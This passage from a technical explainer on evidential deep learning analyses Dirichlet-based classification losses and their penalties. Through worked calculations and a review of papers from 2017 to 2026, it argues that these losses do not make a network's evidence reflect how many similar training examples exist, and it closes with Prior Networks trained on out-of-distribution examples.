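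They chose squared error because the other two losses gave "excessively high belief masses" and less stable results in their trials. They left the theoretical explanation to future work. In later experiments, the other two losses did better, at least on accuracy. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, trained networks with exponential outputs on CIFAR-100 and got 43 per cent accuracy with squared error and 76 per cent with each of the alternatives. They attribute the lower accuracy to squared error never exceeding two, however wrong the answer is.

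The expected squared error has a convenient form. The average of a squared quantity is its squared average plus its variance, so the loss for one example splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k} \underbrace{(y_k - \hat{p}_k)^2}_{\text{error}} + \underbrace{\frac{\hat{p}_k(1-\hat{p}_k)}{S+1}}_{\text{variance}}$$

Here $y_k$ is one for the correct class and zero otherwise, and $\hat{p}_k$ is the expected probability. Sensoy and colleagues proved three propositions about this loss:

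1. For every class, the variance part is smaller than the error part, so fitting the label takes priority over narrowing the distribution.
2. Adding evidence for the correct class reduces the error. Its share of the total rises and every other share falls.
3. Removing evidence from the wrong class that has the most also reduces the error.

All three are true and explain why the network learns to classify. But each concerns a single example and shows only whether evidence should rise or fall. None relates the final amount of evidence to the rest of the training set.

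### The loss on one example

The example is a single cross in a two-class problem, with the parameter for "cross" listed first. The penalty in the table is the additional term described below, at full weight.

| Dirichlet parameters | Error | Variance | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 3, 1 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 31, 1 | 0.0020 | 0.0018 | 0 | 0.0038 |
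| 31, 31 | 0.500 | 0.008 | 2.466 | 2.974 |
| 1, 31 | 1.877 | 0.002 | 2.466 | 4.345 |

For parameters (3, 1), the expected probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The error is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, and the variance is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 5 = 0.075, which gives 0.200. Raising the evidence for "cross" from 2 to 30 reduces the loss to about 0.0038. In general, with evidence e for the correct class and none for the other, the two parts add up to

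$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{4}{(e+2)(e+3)}$$

This expression keeps falling as e grows, so it has no minimum. It doesn't include distance or the number of examples. If the cross is the only one of its kind, (31, 1) still has a lower loss than (3, 1), although a neighbour count would give only (2, 1). If three thousand similar crosses surround it, each contributes the same expression. Having more examples means that training applies the formula more often, but it doesn't change which outputs have a lower loss.

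In practice training stops at some point, so the amount of evidence the network outputs depends partly on how long it trained and how easily it could raise its scores. The next section describes the problem more precisely, using proofs of what such losses converge to.

### The penalty on misleading evidence

Training with the squared-error loss can also leave a network producing evidence for wrong classes. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to treat a large circle as evidence for the digit zero. A six can contain the same circle. If such sixes are rare, reducing the evidence from circles may raise the loss on zeros more than it lowers the loss on sixes, so the network keeps producing the misleading evidence.

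They therefore added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is zero when the two are identical. The calculation first resets the correct class's parameter to one, which removes its evidence. It then measures the divergence of the remaining Dirichlet distribution from the flat one, in which every parameter is one. With two classes and evidence n for the wrong class, the penalty is

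$$\log(n+1) - \frac{n}{n+1}$$

Parameters (3, 1) and (31, 1) both become (1, 1) after the reset, so their penalty is zero. The penalty therefore does not limit evidence for the correct class.

The penalty's weight rises by 0.1 with each pass through the training data, reaching 1 at the tenth pass. If the penalty were applied at full strength from the start, it could push an example towards zero evidence before the network had learned to classify it.

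The penalty has an awkward effect at the boundary point, where half the training examples are crosses and half are circles. Any evidence for either class is misleading for half of them. If the network can choose its output there freely and gives all these examples the same output, then without the penalty the average loss falls as evidence for both classes grows, and the uncertainty mass approaches zero. With the penalty at full weight, the average loss is lowest at evidence of about 0.12 per class, where the uncertainty mass is 0.89. Neither result depends on the number of examples at the boundary point.

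An uncertainty mass of 0.89 contradicts the 2018 goal of low uncertainty at the boundary point. But it is consistent with what Sensoy and colleagues said they wanted the penalty to do, which was to shrink total evidence to zero for an example the network cannot classify correctly. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, likewise describe high uncertainty at class boundaries as an intentional part of the design. This behaviour might well suit an application that needs a warning whenever the network may be wrong. However, a large uncertainty mass can then result from conflicting examples as well as from a lack of examples.

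The result also depends heavily on the penalty's weight, which developers now vary widely. The software library described in *probly* (2026) raises the weight to 1 over 100 passes for CIFAR-10, but only to 0.01 over five passes for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. In the two-class boundary calculation, changing the weight from 1 to 0.01 lowers the best uncertainty mass from 0.89 to 0.04 for the same data.

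### The original experiments

Sensoy and colleagues first tested their version of LeNet on the rotated digit 1 that an ordinary LeNet had classified with high confidence as a 2 and then a 5. Their network's class probabilities fell sharply and its uncertainty rose once the rotation passed about 50 degrees. This was the desired response, because the network had not learned to handle rotated digits.

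The larger tests compared the evidential network with ordinary softmax training, dropout, an ensemble of networks and several Bayesian networks, which maintain a distribution over their own parameters. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the evidential network had an accuracy of 99.3 per cent, and the others ranged from 99.1 to 99.5. On photographs from five CIFAR-10 classes (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks), it reached 83 per cent, compared with 76 for softmax and 84 for the two best alternatives. The new output layer therefore caused little loss of accuracy on these tasks.

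They then tested the digit networks on images of letters and the photograph networks on the other five CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer). Every class the networks can choose is wrong for these images, so a good method should spread its probabilities evenly. The evidential networks came closer to this than any of the alternatives.

The last test used adversarial inputs, which are images with small changes calculated to make a network fail. The researchers computed these changes for each network from its own parameters. On altered digits, dropout kept the highest accuracy but was confident even when wrong. The evidential network made more mistakes but assigned high uncertainty to them.

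These were strong results for 2018, but they reveal little about whether the network counts similar training examples. To be fair to the competing methods, which produce no uncertainty mass, Sensoy and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy in all these comparisons. Entropy cannot distinguish missing evidence from evenly conflicting evidence, so the results show that the probabilities became more even on unfamiliar images, but not whether the total evidence fell.

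One figure did use the uncertainty mass, showing that accuracy on familiar images rose towards 100 per cent as the network answered only when that mass was low. This helps catch mistakes, but none of the experiments varied the number of similar training examples. The adversarial test even conflicts with a simple count of similar examples, because a slightly altered digit has nearly the same neighbours among raw pixels as the original.

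### Examples that stop teaching the network

Training changes a network's parameters in proportion to the slope of the loss, so an example on which the slope is zero has no effect. Pandey and Yu proved that this happens whenever an evidential network outputs zero evidence for every class. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to a score is its slope with respect to the evidence times the slope of the function that converts scores to evidence. The slope of that function is zero for every negative score with ReLU, and approaches zero as the evidence does with softplus and the exponential.

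Suppose a two-class network gives both classes a score of −5. With softmax and cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is −0.5, which pushes that score up strongly. With the logarithmic evidential loss, the slope is only about −0.003 for both softplus and the exponential, and exactly zero for ReLU. The penalty does not change these slopes, because it does not depend on the evidence for the correct class.

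To show the effect, Pandey and Yu trained a LeNet on four handwritten digits, with ReLU outputs, squared error and no penalty. A softmax network quickly learned all four. The evidential network learned two and output zero evidence for the other two, so its accuracy stayed at 50 per cent. On CIFAR-100, a network with ReLU and squared error reached 36 per cent accuracy, almost 40 points below softmax.

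They also counted how many of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images ended up with almost no evidence, which they defined as an average of at most 0.01 per class. With the logarithmic loss and a full penalty, the count was all 50,000 for ReLU, 29,483 for softplus and 48,318 for the exponential. This is wrong by the standard of the 2018 goal, because every training image has at least one example nearby, itself. The kernel count from the previous section would give each image at least one unit of evidence.

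The repair adds a term that rewards evidence for the correct class, weighted by the current uncertainty mass u. With exponential outputs, the slope this term adds is exactly −u, so it is steepest at zero evidence and flattens as evidence grows. The number of images with almost no evidence fell to 30. Accuracy rose only from 76.1 to 76.4 per cent with the logarithmic loss, but from 43 to 76 per cent with squared error.

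In 2025 Pandey and colleagues generalised the repair. They apply the new term to the score itself, so it also works with ReLU. The term equals −u times the correct class's score when that score is negative. They also propose a new output function that equals exp(o) for negative scores and o + 1 for positive ones. It keeps the exponential's larger slope near zero evidence but stops evidence from growing exponentially at high scores.

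The repair lets the network learn from every training example, but the network's evidence is still not a count of examples. The strength of the repair's push depends on the uncertainty mass the network assigns to each example, so an isolated image and one with a thousand close neighbours receive the same push if the network currently assigns them the same uncertainty.

### Removing parts of the original loss

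R-EDL, a 2024 conference paper by Chen and colleagues, simplifies the method by dropping the variance part of the loss, and it makes the prior weight adjustable. Their extended version, Re-EDL, also drops the penalty, leaving only the squared difference between the expected probabilities and the label.

Chen and colleagues object that the variance term encourages overconfidence because it can reach zero only with infinite evidence. The objection is fair, but removing the term does not solve the problem. For the single cross, the remaining loss is 2/(e + 2)², which also keeps falling as evidence grows. An adjustable prior weight makes the scale of evidence even less definite. Evidence of 3 with 0.1 added to each parameter gives the same probabilities, loss and uncertainty mass as evidence of 30 with 1 added.

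Their case against the penalty is stronger. A badly written 3 may look like an 8, and a network should be able to output some evidence for both. The penalty discourages this on every training example, including those the network classifies correctly. Dropping the penalty allows the mixture of beliefs that the 2018 goal requires at the boundary point.

Chen and colleagues measured the penalty's effect on CIFAR-10 by training both versions with and without it. The table gives average evidence per test image.

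| Loss | Penalty | Correct class | Other classes | Unfamiliar images, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | 283 | 1.7 | 29 |
| Original | no | 1,123 | 49 | 471 |
| Re-EDL | yes | 70 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Re-EDL | no | 830 | 32 | 302 |

The training images were the same in all four cases, yet evidence for the correct class ranged from 70 to 1,123, so it is hard to interpret any of these numbers as an amount of data. Without the penalty, the original loss gives unfamiliar images an average evidence of 471, which corresponds to an uncertainty mass of about 0.02 with ten classes. The goal is a value near one at the remote point. Even so, the score for detecting unfamiliar images rose from 82.3 to 84.5 when Chen and colleagues removed the penalty. Detection only requires a difference in evidence between familiar and unfamiliar images, and the familiar ones had even more.

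*Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason why the simplified loss behaves so much like the original. For smooth losses, averaging the loss over the Dirichlet distribution and computing it from the expected probabilities give results that differ by order 1/(S + 1). With squared error, the difference is the variance term. The difference is small when evidence is high, and training is meant to produce high evidence for well-supported inputs.

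They also show that an ordinary softmax classifier fits the same scheme if each Dirichlet parameter is exp(o), with nothing added. Multiplying all the parameters by the same number then leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine how large the parameters should be.

Their experiments, on recordings of 30 spoken words, led to the opposite conclusion about the penalty. They withheld each network's most uncertain answers until 99.9 per cent of the remaining answers were correct, then measured the share of all recordings it still answered correctly. With uncertainty mass used to decide which answers to withhold, an evidential network trained on expected cross-entropy scored 47 per cent without the penalty and 82 per cent with it. A softmax network scored 62 per cent without the penalty and 80 per cent with it. The gap is wide, although the results without the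 penalty varied considerably between runs.

The two findings are compatible because they come from different tasks. Chen and colleagues tested for unfamiliar kinds of image, while Hayta and colleagues tested for mistakes on familiar words. As the boundary calculation shows, the penalty lowers evidence where labels conflict, and mistakes are likely on those inputs. The penalty probably makes uncertainty mass a better error detector by making it respond to conflicting labels, not only to missing data. Entropy still did best in the speech test, with 88 per cent for plain softmax.

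### A distribution with more than one peak

A Dirichlet distribution with parameters (31, 31) has a single peak at even probabilities, as if the label were a coin toss. It cannot represent the belief that an ambiguous digit is definitely a 7 or definitely a 9 but that one cannot tell which. Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, replace it with a flexible Dirichlet distribution, a weighted mixture with one component per class:

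$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \, D(\mathbf{p}\,|\,\boldsymbol{\alpha} + \tau \mathbf{e}_k)$$

The network outputs the shared parameters α, the weights $q_k$, which sum to one, and a positive number τ. The vector $\mathbf{e}_k$ has a one in position k and zeros elsewhere, so the component for class k adds τ only to that class's parameter. With α = (1, 1), τ = 30 and equal weights, the mixture is half Dirichlet(31, 1) and half Dirichlet(1, 31), so its peaks lie near certainty for either class. If τ = 1 and the weights are proportional to α, the mixture reduces to the ordinary Dirichlet distribution.

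The loss is the expected squared error under this mixture plus the squared difference between the weights and the label. Yoon and Kim measure epistemic uncertainty by the total variance of the class probabilities instead of by uncertainty mass. The two-peaked example scores 0.44 on this measure, compared with 0.17 for a flat distribution and 0.008 for (31, 31). So an input with strongly conflicting interpretations can count as more uncertain than one with no evidence for any class. That may suit a sharp boundary, where a better feature would determine the class, but it departs from the 2018 goal.

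On CIFAR-10, the method reached 91.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.6 per cent for the original. It also detected unfamiliar images better and took only 1.3 per cent longer to run.

Yoon and Kim also ran one of the few direct tests of how uncertainty changes with the amount of training data. They trained networks on seven subsets of CIFAR-10, from 500 images to all 50,000, and averaged the epistemic uncertainty over a fixed test set. With more data, this average fell steadily for their method but not for the original. The result is encouraging, but accuracy also rose with the size of the training set, and more accurate networks tend to have narrower distributions under this loss, so it does not show that the network counts nearby examples. A test of the 2018 goal would also compare inputs from sparse and dense regions of the same training set. The new loss does not account for that difference,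 and Yoon and Kim acknowledge that the method still needs an added term to control epistemic uncertainty.

### Bayesian versions from 2026

Two papers from May 2026 derive the loss from Bayes' rule. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interprets the evidence as a number of imagined observations that update a prior Dirichlet distribution. Each label adds an adjustable amount τ to a parameter, whereas each draw in the urn example adds one. The loss is the expected cross-entropy plus a divergence from the prior, weighted by 1/τ. Unlike the 2018 penalty, this divergence includes the correct class.

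That change gives each example a definite target. For a single label, the loss is lowest when the evidence is τ for the labelled class and zero for the others. But τ is a training setting shared by all inputs, so it doesn't depend on how many neighbours a particular input has. Liu and colleagues set it with a schedule based on the network's Dirichlet strengths during training. The prior weight falls from K towards a constant as evidence grows, much as Jøsang and his co-authors had proposed.

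Liu and colleagues support their interpretation by showing that uncertainty mass closely follows mutual information and variance. For large S, mutual information is about (K − 1)/2S, which gives the 0.012 bits found earlier for the boundary point. But all three measures come from the same Dirichlet parameters, so they would agree even if the parameters were unrelated to the amount of data. Liu and colleagues also accept earlier criticism that the uncertainty does not go to zero with unlimited data.

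*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) mainly addresses the unlimited evidence that the 2018 loss allows for the correct class. Networks can lower that loss by making their features and parameters larger, and an unfamiliar image that produces large features then gets large evidence too. As a result, the original method can do worse than guessing at identifying unfamiliar images. In one of the paper's tests on medical images, a network trained with that method on photographs of blood cells was given pairs of one blood cell and one abdominal scan. It ranked the scan as the more unfamiliar in only 15 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

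Tang and colleagues also extend the divergence to all classes. With the weight of 0.5 that they use for CIFAR-10, the total loss for the single cross now has a minimum at evidence of about 1.6, which leaves an uncertainty mass of 0.55. The evidence no longer grows without limit, but it settles at the same value whether there is one cross or thirty thousand.

Their second change makes the evidence depend on a form of distance again. The network learns one prototype per class and computes evidence from the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle) between the input's features and each prototype. This caps the evidence, however large the features become. The average score for separating blood cells from three other kinds of medical image rose from 30 per cent with the original method to 75 per cent.

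The angle only partly reflects how close an input is to the training data. Two inputs with features (1, 0) and (1000, 0) lie in the same direction, so they receive identical evidence even if all the training examples are close to the first. Like Denœux's prototypes, each class direction indicates where a class lies but not how many examples it represents.

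## Why the training loss does not count examples

For the single cross in the previous section, the loss kept falling as evidence grew, however many other crosses lay nearby. A penalty can stop that growth, but it does not turn the evidence into a count. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved this for a wide class of losses and worked out the output that training aims for. Their argument needs three assumptions:

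- The loss is an average over training examples, and each term depends only on one example's label and the network's output for that input.
- The network is flexible enough to give any output at one input, whatever it outputs at the others.
- Training reaches the lowest possible loss.

Under these assumptions, we can find the best output for each input separately. If many training examples are so alike that they amount to the same input, the best output for that input depends only on the proportions of their labels. The number of examples scales their part of the loss but doesn't move its minimum, as with the single cross.

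### The total evidence is fixed in advance

The losses in question are the expected cross-entropy plus a penalty of λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network's Dirichlet distribution from the flat one. Shen and colleagues show that three published losses are all this loss in different notation, although their inventors justified them in quite different ways.

Write $q(\mathbf{p})$ for the distribution the network outputs, $q_0$ for the flat distribution and $\eta_k$ for the true probability of class k at this input. The average loss there is

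$$L(q) = \int q(\mathbf{p}) \Big[-\sum_k \eta_k \log p_k\Big] d\mathbf{p} + \lambda \int q(\mathbf{p}) \log \frac{q(\mathbf{p})}{q_0(\mathbf{p})}\, d\mathbf{p}$$

Now take λ outside as a common factor and write ν for 1/λ. The sum of logarithms becomes the logarithm of a product, and the two integrals merge:

$$L(q) = \lambda \int q(\mathbf{p}) \log \frac{q(\mathbf{p})}{q_0(\mathbf{p}) \prod_k p_k^{\nu \eta_k}}\, d\mathbf{p}$$

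Apart from a constant, this is λ times the divergence of q from the distribution proportional to the denominator. A divergence is smallest when the two distributions are identical, and the denominator has the form of a Dirichlet density. The best parameters are therefore

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \nu \eta_k$$

The class probabilities sum to one, so the total evidence is ν and the uncertainty mass is K/(K + ν). With two classes, a penalty weight of 0.1 and a region where 90 per cent of examples are crosses, the evidence is 9 for crosses and 1 for circles. The uncertainty mass is 0.17 whether the region contains ten examples or ten thousand.

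In the urn example, Bayes' rule also starts from a flat distribution, yet n draws give evidence of n. This is because Bayes' rule applies the penalty for diverging from the prior only once. It minimises n times the average cross-entropy plus that single divergence, so the data outweigh the prior as n grows. The training loss adds the divergence once for every example, so n multiplies both parts and cancels. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, had already noted that, for this reason, the prior's influence does not fade with more data.

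They also considered letting λ shrink as the training set grows, but objected that someone outside the network would then control its uncertainty. In the formula, setting λ to one over the size of the training set gives every input an evidence count equal to that size. To get a local count, a developer would have to set λ at each input to one over the number of similar examples, which is the number the network was supposed to learn.

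Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, reach the same formula from a different starting point. They prove that training with this loss is equivalent to approximate Bayesian inference in a model where every training example has its own class probabilities. It is as if each photograph had its own urn, and someone drew only one ball from it and counted that ball ν times. In this model, one photograph's label provides no information about another's probabilities.

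Their result also applies to a finite training set in which no two photographs are identical. A network that fits such a set perfectly gives each photograph evidence of ν for its own label and none for any other class, even at the boundary point, where half the neighbours have the other label. Carlotti and colleagues propose multiplying the evidence by an estimate of the data density instead of relying on ν alone.

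### The sample-size experiment

Shen and colleagues tested the prediction by training several evidential networks on samples of different sizes and measuring accuracy and mutual information on a fixed test set. Accuracy rose with sample size, while average mutual information stayed almost constant. They saw similar behaviour on synthetic two-dimensional data.

The result agrees with Yoon and Kim's for the original 2018 method, and both are averages over a whole test set. Still, if the evidence were a count of similar examples, its average would probably change with a much larger training set. Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to the use of a single network. They trained one network to imitate many networks fitted to different subsets of the training data, and its uncertainty does fall with more data.

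### Certainty without a penalty, and a disputed proof

Bengs and colleagues (2022) started with two modest requirements for a loss. As data accumulate, the uncertainty of the output that minimizes it should fall on average, and that output should converge to the true class probabilities. They studied repeated tosses of one coin, so the question of which inputs count as similar did not arise.

Without a penalty, the loss fails the first requirement. Squared error and cross-entropy are both convex in the probabilities, so the average loss over a spread of probabilities is never below the loss at their mean. The classifier therefore gets the lowest loss by putting all the weight on the mean, whatever the sample size. For example, after one head and one tail, the loss is lowest when the classifier is completely certain that the coin is fair.

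They argued that when the loss includes a penalty, a large λ breaks the second requirement and a small λ breaks the first. The claim about a large λ is easy to check with the formula. At λ = 1, a million tosses of a fair coin give parameters of 1.5 and 1.5, and so an uncertainty mass of 0.67.

Shen and colleagues object that both proofs set the entropy of a point mass, meaning complete certainty about the probabilities, to zero. The objection is correct, because the entropy of a continuous distribution falls without limit as its density narrows, so a point mass has an entropy of minus infinity. Complete certainty therefore receives an infinite penalty and can't be the minimum for any positive λ, which invalidates the theorem about small λ. The conclusion about large λ holds in a stronger form, because the formula shows that the output never reaches complete certainty for any positive λ.

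Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) also state in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that complete certainty no longer minimises the loss once there is a penalty. Their group includes all of the 2022 paper's three authors.

The simulations in the 2022 paper probably used a different penalty from the one in its formula. For a fair coin with λ = 0.1, the reported entropy of the best output falls from 6.53 bits at 100 tosses to 4.87 at 1,000. The formula applies the penalty to every toss, which would keep the entropy the same apart from random variation in the share of heads. Applying the penalty once to the whole set of tosses gives exactly the reported values. This is the Bayesian version, in which uncertainty falls with the number of tosses, as it should.

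### What one label cannot reveal

These results concern particular losses, and another loss might do better. In a follow-up, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss could work. They built on the idea of a proper scoring rule, a loss that forecasters can never expect to lower by reporting probabilities other than the ones they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. Cross-entropy and squared error are both strictly proper for class probabilities, which is why they suit ordinary classifiers. The paper examines whether a loss can also be strictly proper for a whole distribution over class probabilities when only labels are observed.

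A short argument shows that none can be strictly proper. Take one forecaster whose belief is the Dirichlet distribution with parameters (31, 31) and another whose belief is (1, 1). Both expect the next label to be a cross with probability 0.5. For any report r and any loss L, both therefore calculate the same expected loss:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} L(r, \text{cross}) + \tfrac{1}{2} L(r, \text{circle})$$

The same report minimises the expected loss for both forecasters, so the loss cannot lead both to report honestly. Their beliefs correspond to the boundary point and the remote point, the two cases a classifier most needs to separate to meet the 2018 goal.

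In a 2023 theorem, Bengs and colleagues go further and claim that a loss can't be proper even in the weaker sense if it meets either of two conditions, which they acknowledge do not cover every loss. One condition is that the loss is continuous and falls exactly when the expected probability of the correct class rises. This part of the theorem is too strong, because with two classes the squared error of the expected probabilities (the simplified loss of Chen and colleagues) meets the condition, and an honest report always minimises its expected value. But (1, 1) and (31, 31) get the same loss, so it can't distinguish between different amounts of evidence. The important conclusion, that no such loss is strictly proper, still holds.

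Shen and colleagues reply that the result has limited scope, because a network can instead learn to match a precomputed target distribution, such as the kernel estimate that Zhao and colleagues used as a teacher. The reply is fair for methods of that kind, but it does not help a network trained on labels alone, and the target still has to come from some other way of measuring how much data there is.

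### The 2018 loss where labels conflict

Shen, Bengs, Carlotti and their colleagues each analyze a penalty that applies to every class's evidence. The penalty Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018 first removes the evidence for the correct class, so the formula $1 + \nu\eta_k$ does not describe their loss. But the reasoning about separate inputs still applies, and we can find the minimum directly.

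Consider a region where half the examples are crosses and half are circles, and suppose the network outputs evidence e for each class at all of them. The expected probabilities are even, so the error part of the loss is always 0.5. The Dirichlet strength is 2e + 2, which makes the variance part 0.5/(2e + 3). Whichever label an example has, the other class has evidence e, and the penalty applies to it. At full weight, the average loss is

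$$L(e) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2(2e+3)} + \log(1+e) - \frac{e}{1+e}$$

Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\frac{e}{(1+e)^2} = \frac{1}{(2e+3)^2}$$

The solution is e ≈ 0.12, which gives the uncertainty mass of 2/2.24, or 0.89, from the previous section. A little evidence remains because, at e = 0, the variance part of the loss falls as e increases, while the penalty is flat.

Repeating the calculation for other mixtures shows what the evidence responds to.

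| Share of crosses | Best evidence for crosses, circles | Uncertainty mass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 4.4, 0 | 0.31 |
| 99% | 24, 0 | 0.08 |
| 100% | no limit, 0 | approaches 0 |

With the penalty at full weight, the uncertainty mass measures how much the labels disagree. A region with 90 crosses and 10 circles gets less evidence than one with 5 crosses and no circles, and the circle class gets no belief in the mixed region.

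The next table compares the goal with the outputs that minimise each loss. For the cross-entropy loss, it uses ν = 30, the value most likely to agree with thirty neighbours. It also adds a sparse region to the four test points.

| Place | Goal: evidence, uncertainty mass | Cross-entropy, penalty on all evidence | 2018 loss, full penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, among 30 crosses | (30, 0), 0.06 | (30, 0), 0.06 | (no limit, 0), near 0 |
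| 2, among 30 circles | (0, 30), 0.06 | (0, 30), 0.06 | (0, no limit), near 0 |
| 3, 30 of each | (30, 30), 0.03 | (15, 15), 0.06 | (0.12, 0.12), 0.89 |
| Among 3 crosses | (3, 0), 0.40 | (30, 0), 0.06 | (no limit, 0), near 0 |
| 4, remote | (0, 0), 1 | not determined | not determined |

The cross-entropy loss does fairly well on the first three points, including the boundary point. Its failure is visible only in the sparse region, where three crosses get as much evidence as thirty would. The original four points include no such case, so a classifier could pass the test wherever data exist without counting examples.

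### Far from the training data

Neither loss contains a term that depends on the network's output at the remote point, so that output follows from the architecture and the parameters that happened to fit the data elsewhere.

Two networks can have the same training loss but assign different evidence to inputs outside the training data. Suppose the input is a single number x, with all the crosses at 1 and all the circles at −1. One network has the score 30·max(0, x) for crosses and 30·max(0, −x) for circles, and uses ReLU to turn scores into evidence. Another is the same except that it subtracts 60·max(0, x − 1) from the score for crosses. Both networks give the same scores on every training example, so they have the same loss.

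| Input x | First network: evidence, uncertainty mass | Second network: evidence, uncertainty mass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 0.0625 | 30, 0.0625 |
| 10 | 300, 0.0066 | 0, 1 |
| 100 | 3,000, 0.0007 | 0, 1 |

The second network behaves as the goal requires on this side of the data. The first outputs ten times as much evidence at ten times the distance, even though there are no training examples nearby.

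A network built from ReLU units divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from there the scores change at constant rates. Unless two classes have identical rates in that region, the gap between the top score and the rest almost always grows without limit, and the largest softmax probability approaches one. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

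Their theorem concerns softmax, which depends only on differences between scores, whereas evidence depends on the scores themselves. If at least one class's score is rising in the final region, evidence grows without limit. It grows in proportion to the scaling if ReLU or softplus converts scores to evidence, and exponentially if the exponential function does. If every score is falling, the evidence goes to zero and the uncertainty mass to one. In the second network above, the evidence far to the right is zero, as it should be, but a softmax on the same scores would classify the input as a circle with near certainty. An evidential network can therefore assign high uncertainty far from the data, but training on labels does not encourage this.

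Hein and colleagues contrast this with networks whose scores are weighted sums of Gaussian kernels centred on the training examples. Far from those examples, all the kernels approach zero, so the class probabilities even out. If the kernel is $\exp(-d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance to the training example, and the kernel weights of the two classes differ by at most 10 in total, both probabilities are within 0.01 of one half when the nearest example is at least 2.5 units away.

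The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixels have a maximum brightness, so it doesn't prove that an ordinary unfamiliar photograph will get high evidence. Even when inputs aren't scaled up, the loss doesn't determine the evidence for unfamiliar ones. Shen and colleagues found that a network trained with only the penalised cross-entropy, on synthetic data from three clusters in the plane, could not distinguish the clusters from the empty space around them.

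### Early stopping, smoothness and ranking

This argument assumes that training reaches the minimum of the loss. Real training usually stops earlier, and regions with more examples approach the minimum faster, so the evidence at the stopping point might partly reflect how many examples each region has.

A simplified calculation partly supports this. Suppose gradient descent on the 2018 loss adjusts the evidence e in one region of n crosses independently of everything else. For large e, the total slope is about 8n/e³, so after t steps the evidence is roughly proportional to the fourth root of nt. With exponential outputs, it is roughly proportional to the square root of nt. A region with a thousand times as many examples would then have about 6 times the evidence in the first case and 32 times in the second, so the regions would at least be in the right order.

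However, training time t affects the evidence in the same way as the number of examples n. In the fourth-root case, training for sixteen times as long doubles the evidence everywhere without any new data. Jürgens and colleagues saw the parameters of an unpenalised network still growing after 15,000 passes through 1,000 examples. With a penalty on all evidence, longer training brings sparse regions up to the same total as dense ones, which removes any information about counts that early stopping had preserved. Shen and colleagues also stopped training early, and average uncertainty still did not fall as sample size increased.

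A better objection to the assumption of unlimited flexibility is that a real network is smooth, so changing its output at one input changes its outputs at nearby inputs. This lets neighbouring examples share information, as counting would require, but sharing alone doesn't change the total evidence. If a group of inputs must share one output, the penalised cross-entropy is lowest at $1 + \nu\bar\eta_k$, where $\bar\eta_k$ is the average probability of class k in the group, and the evidence again sums to ν. Smoothness may leave an isolated example with less evidence, if its single term in the loss is too weak to pull the network's output up. It may also extend high evidence from the training data into nearby regions without data. Neither effect makes the evidence a count of examples, and which one occurs depends on the architecture.

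Minimising the loss doesn't guarantee that uncertain inputs rank above certain ones either, so the loss can't be defended by saying that only this ranking matters and the amount of evidence doesn't. Under the penalised cross-entropy, three crosses and three thousand crosses get the same uncertainty. Under the 2018 loss at full penalty, the boundary point with its sixty neighbours ranks as far more uncertain than the three crosses, when the goal is the opposite order.

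The ranking is often useful for unfamiliar photographs, but apparently not because the evidence approximates a count. Shen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with penalty weights from 0.1 down to 0.0001, and smaller weights consistently improved detection of unfamiliar images. At 0.0001, the target for total evidence is 10,000, but the training set had only about 4,000 images per class.

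## Teaching uncertainty with examples from outside the training data

A loss on labelled examples doesn't determine a network's output at a point far from the training data, because no examples lie there. A developer can add inputs from outside the training data and train the network to output zero evidence for them. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee and colleagues (2017) trained softmax classifiers on outside examples, with equal class probabilities as the target. Equal probabilities also fit a point on the boundary between classes, so distinguishing the two cases still requires a network that outputs a Dirichlet distribution.

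### Prior Networks

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, trained a network that outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which they called a Prior Network. They used both labelled training examples and examples from outside the training data. For a labelled example, the target is a sharp Dirichlet distribution concentrated on the labelled class. For an outside example, the target is a flat Dirichlet distribution, in which every parameter is one. The loss is the average divergence between target and output on the labelled examples plus the same average on the outside examples.

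One test of the Prior Network used handwritten digits as the familiar images and characters from Omniglot, a collection of many alphabets, as the unfamiliar ones. The detection score is the percentage of familiar-unfamiliar pairs in which the network assigns higher uncertainty to the unfamiliar image, so guessing scores 50. The Prior Network scored 100 and an ordinary network scored 98.8.

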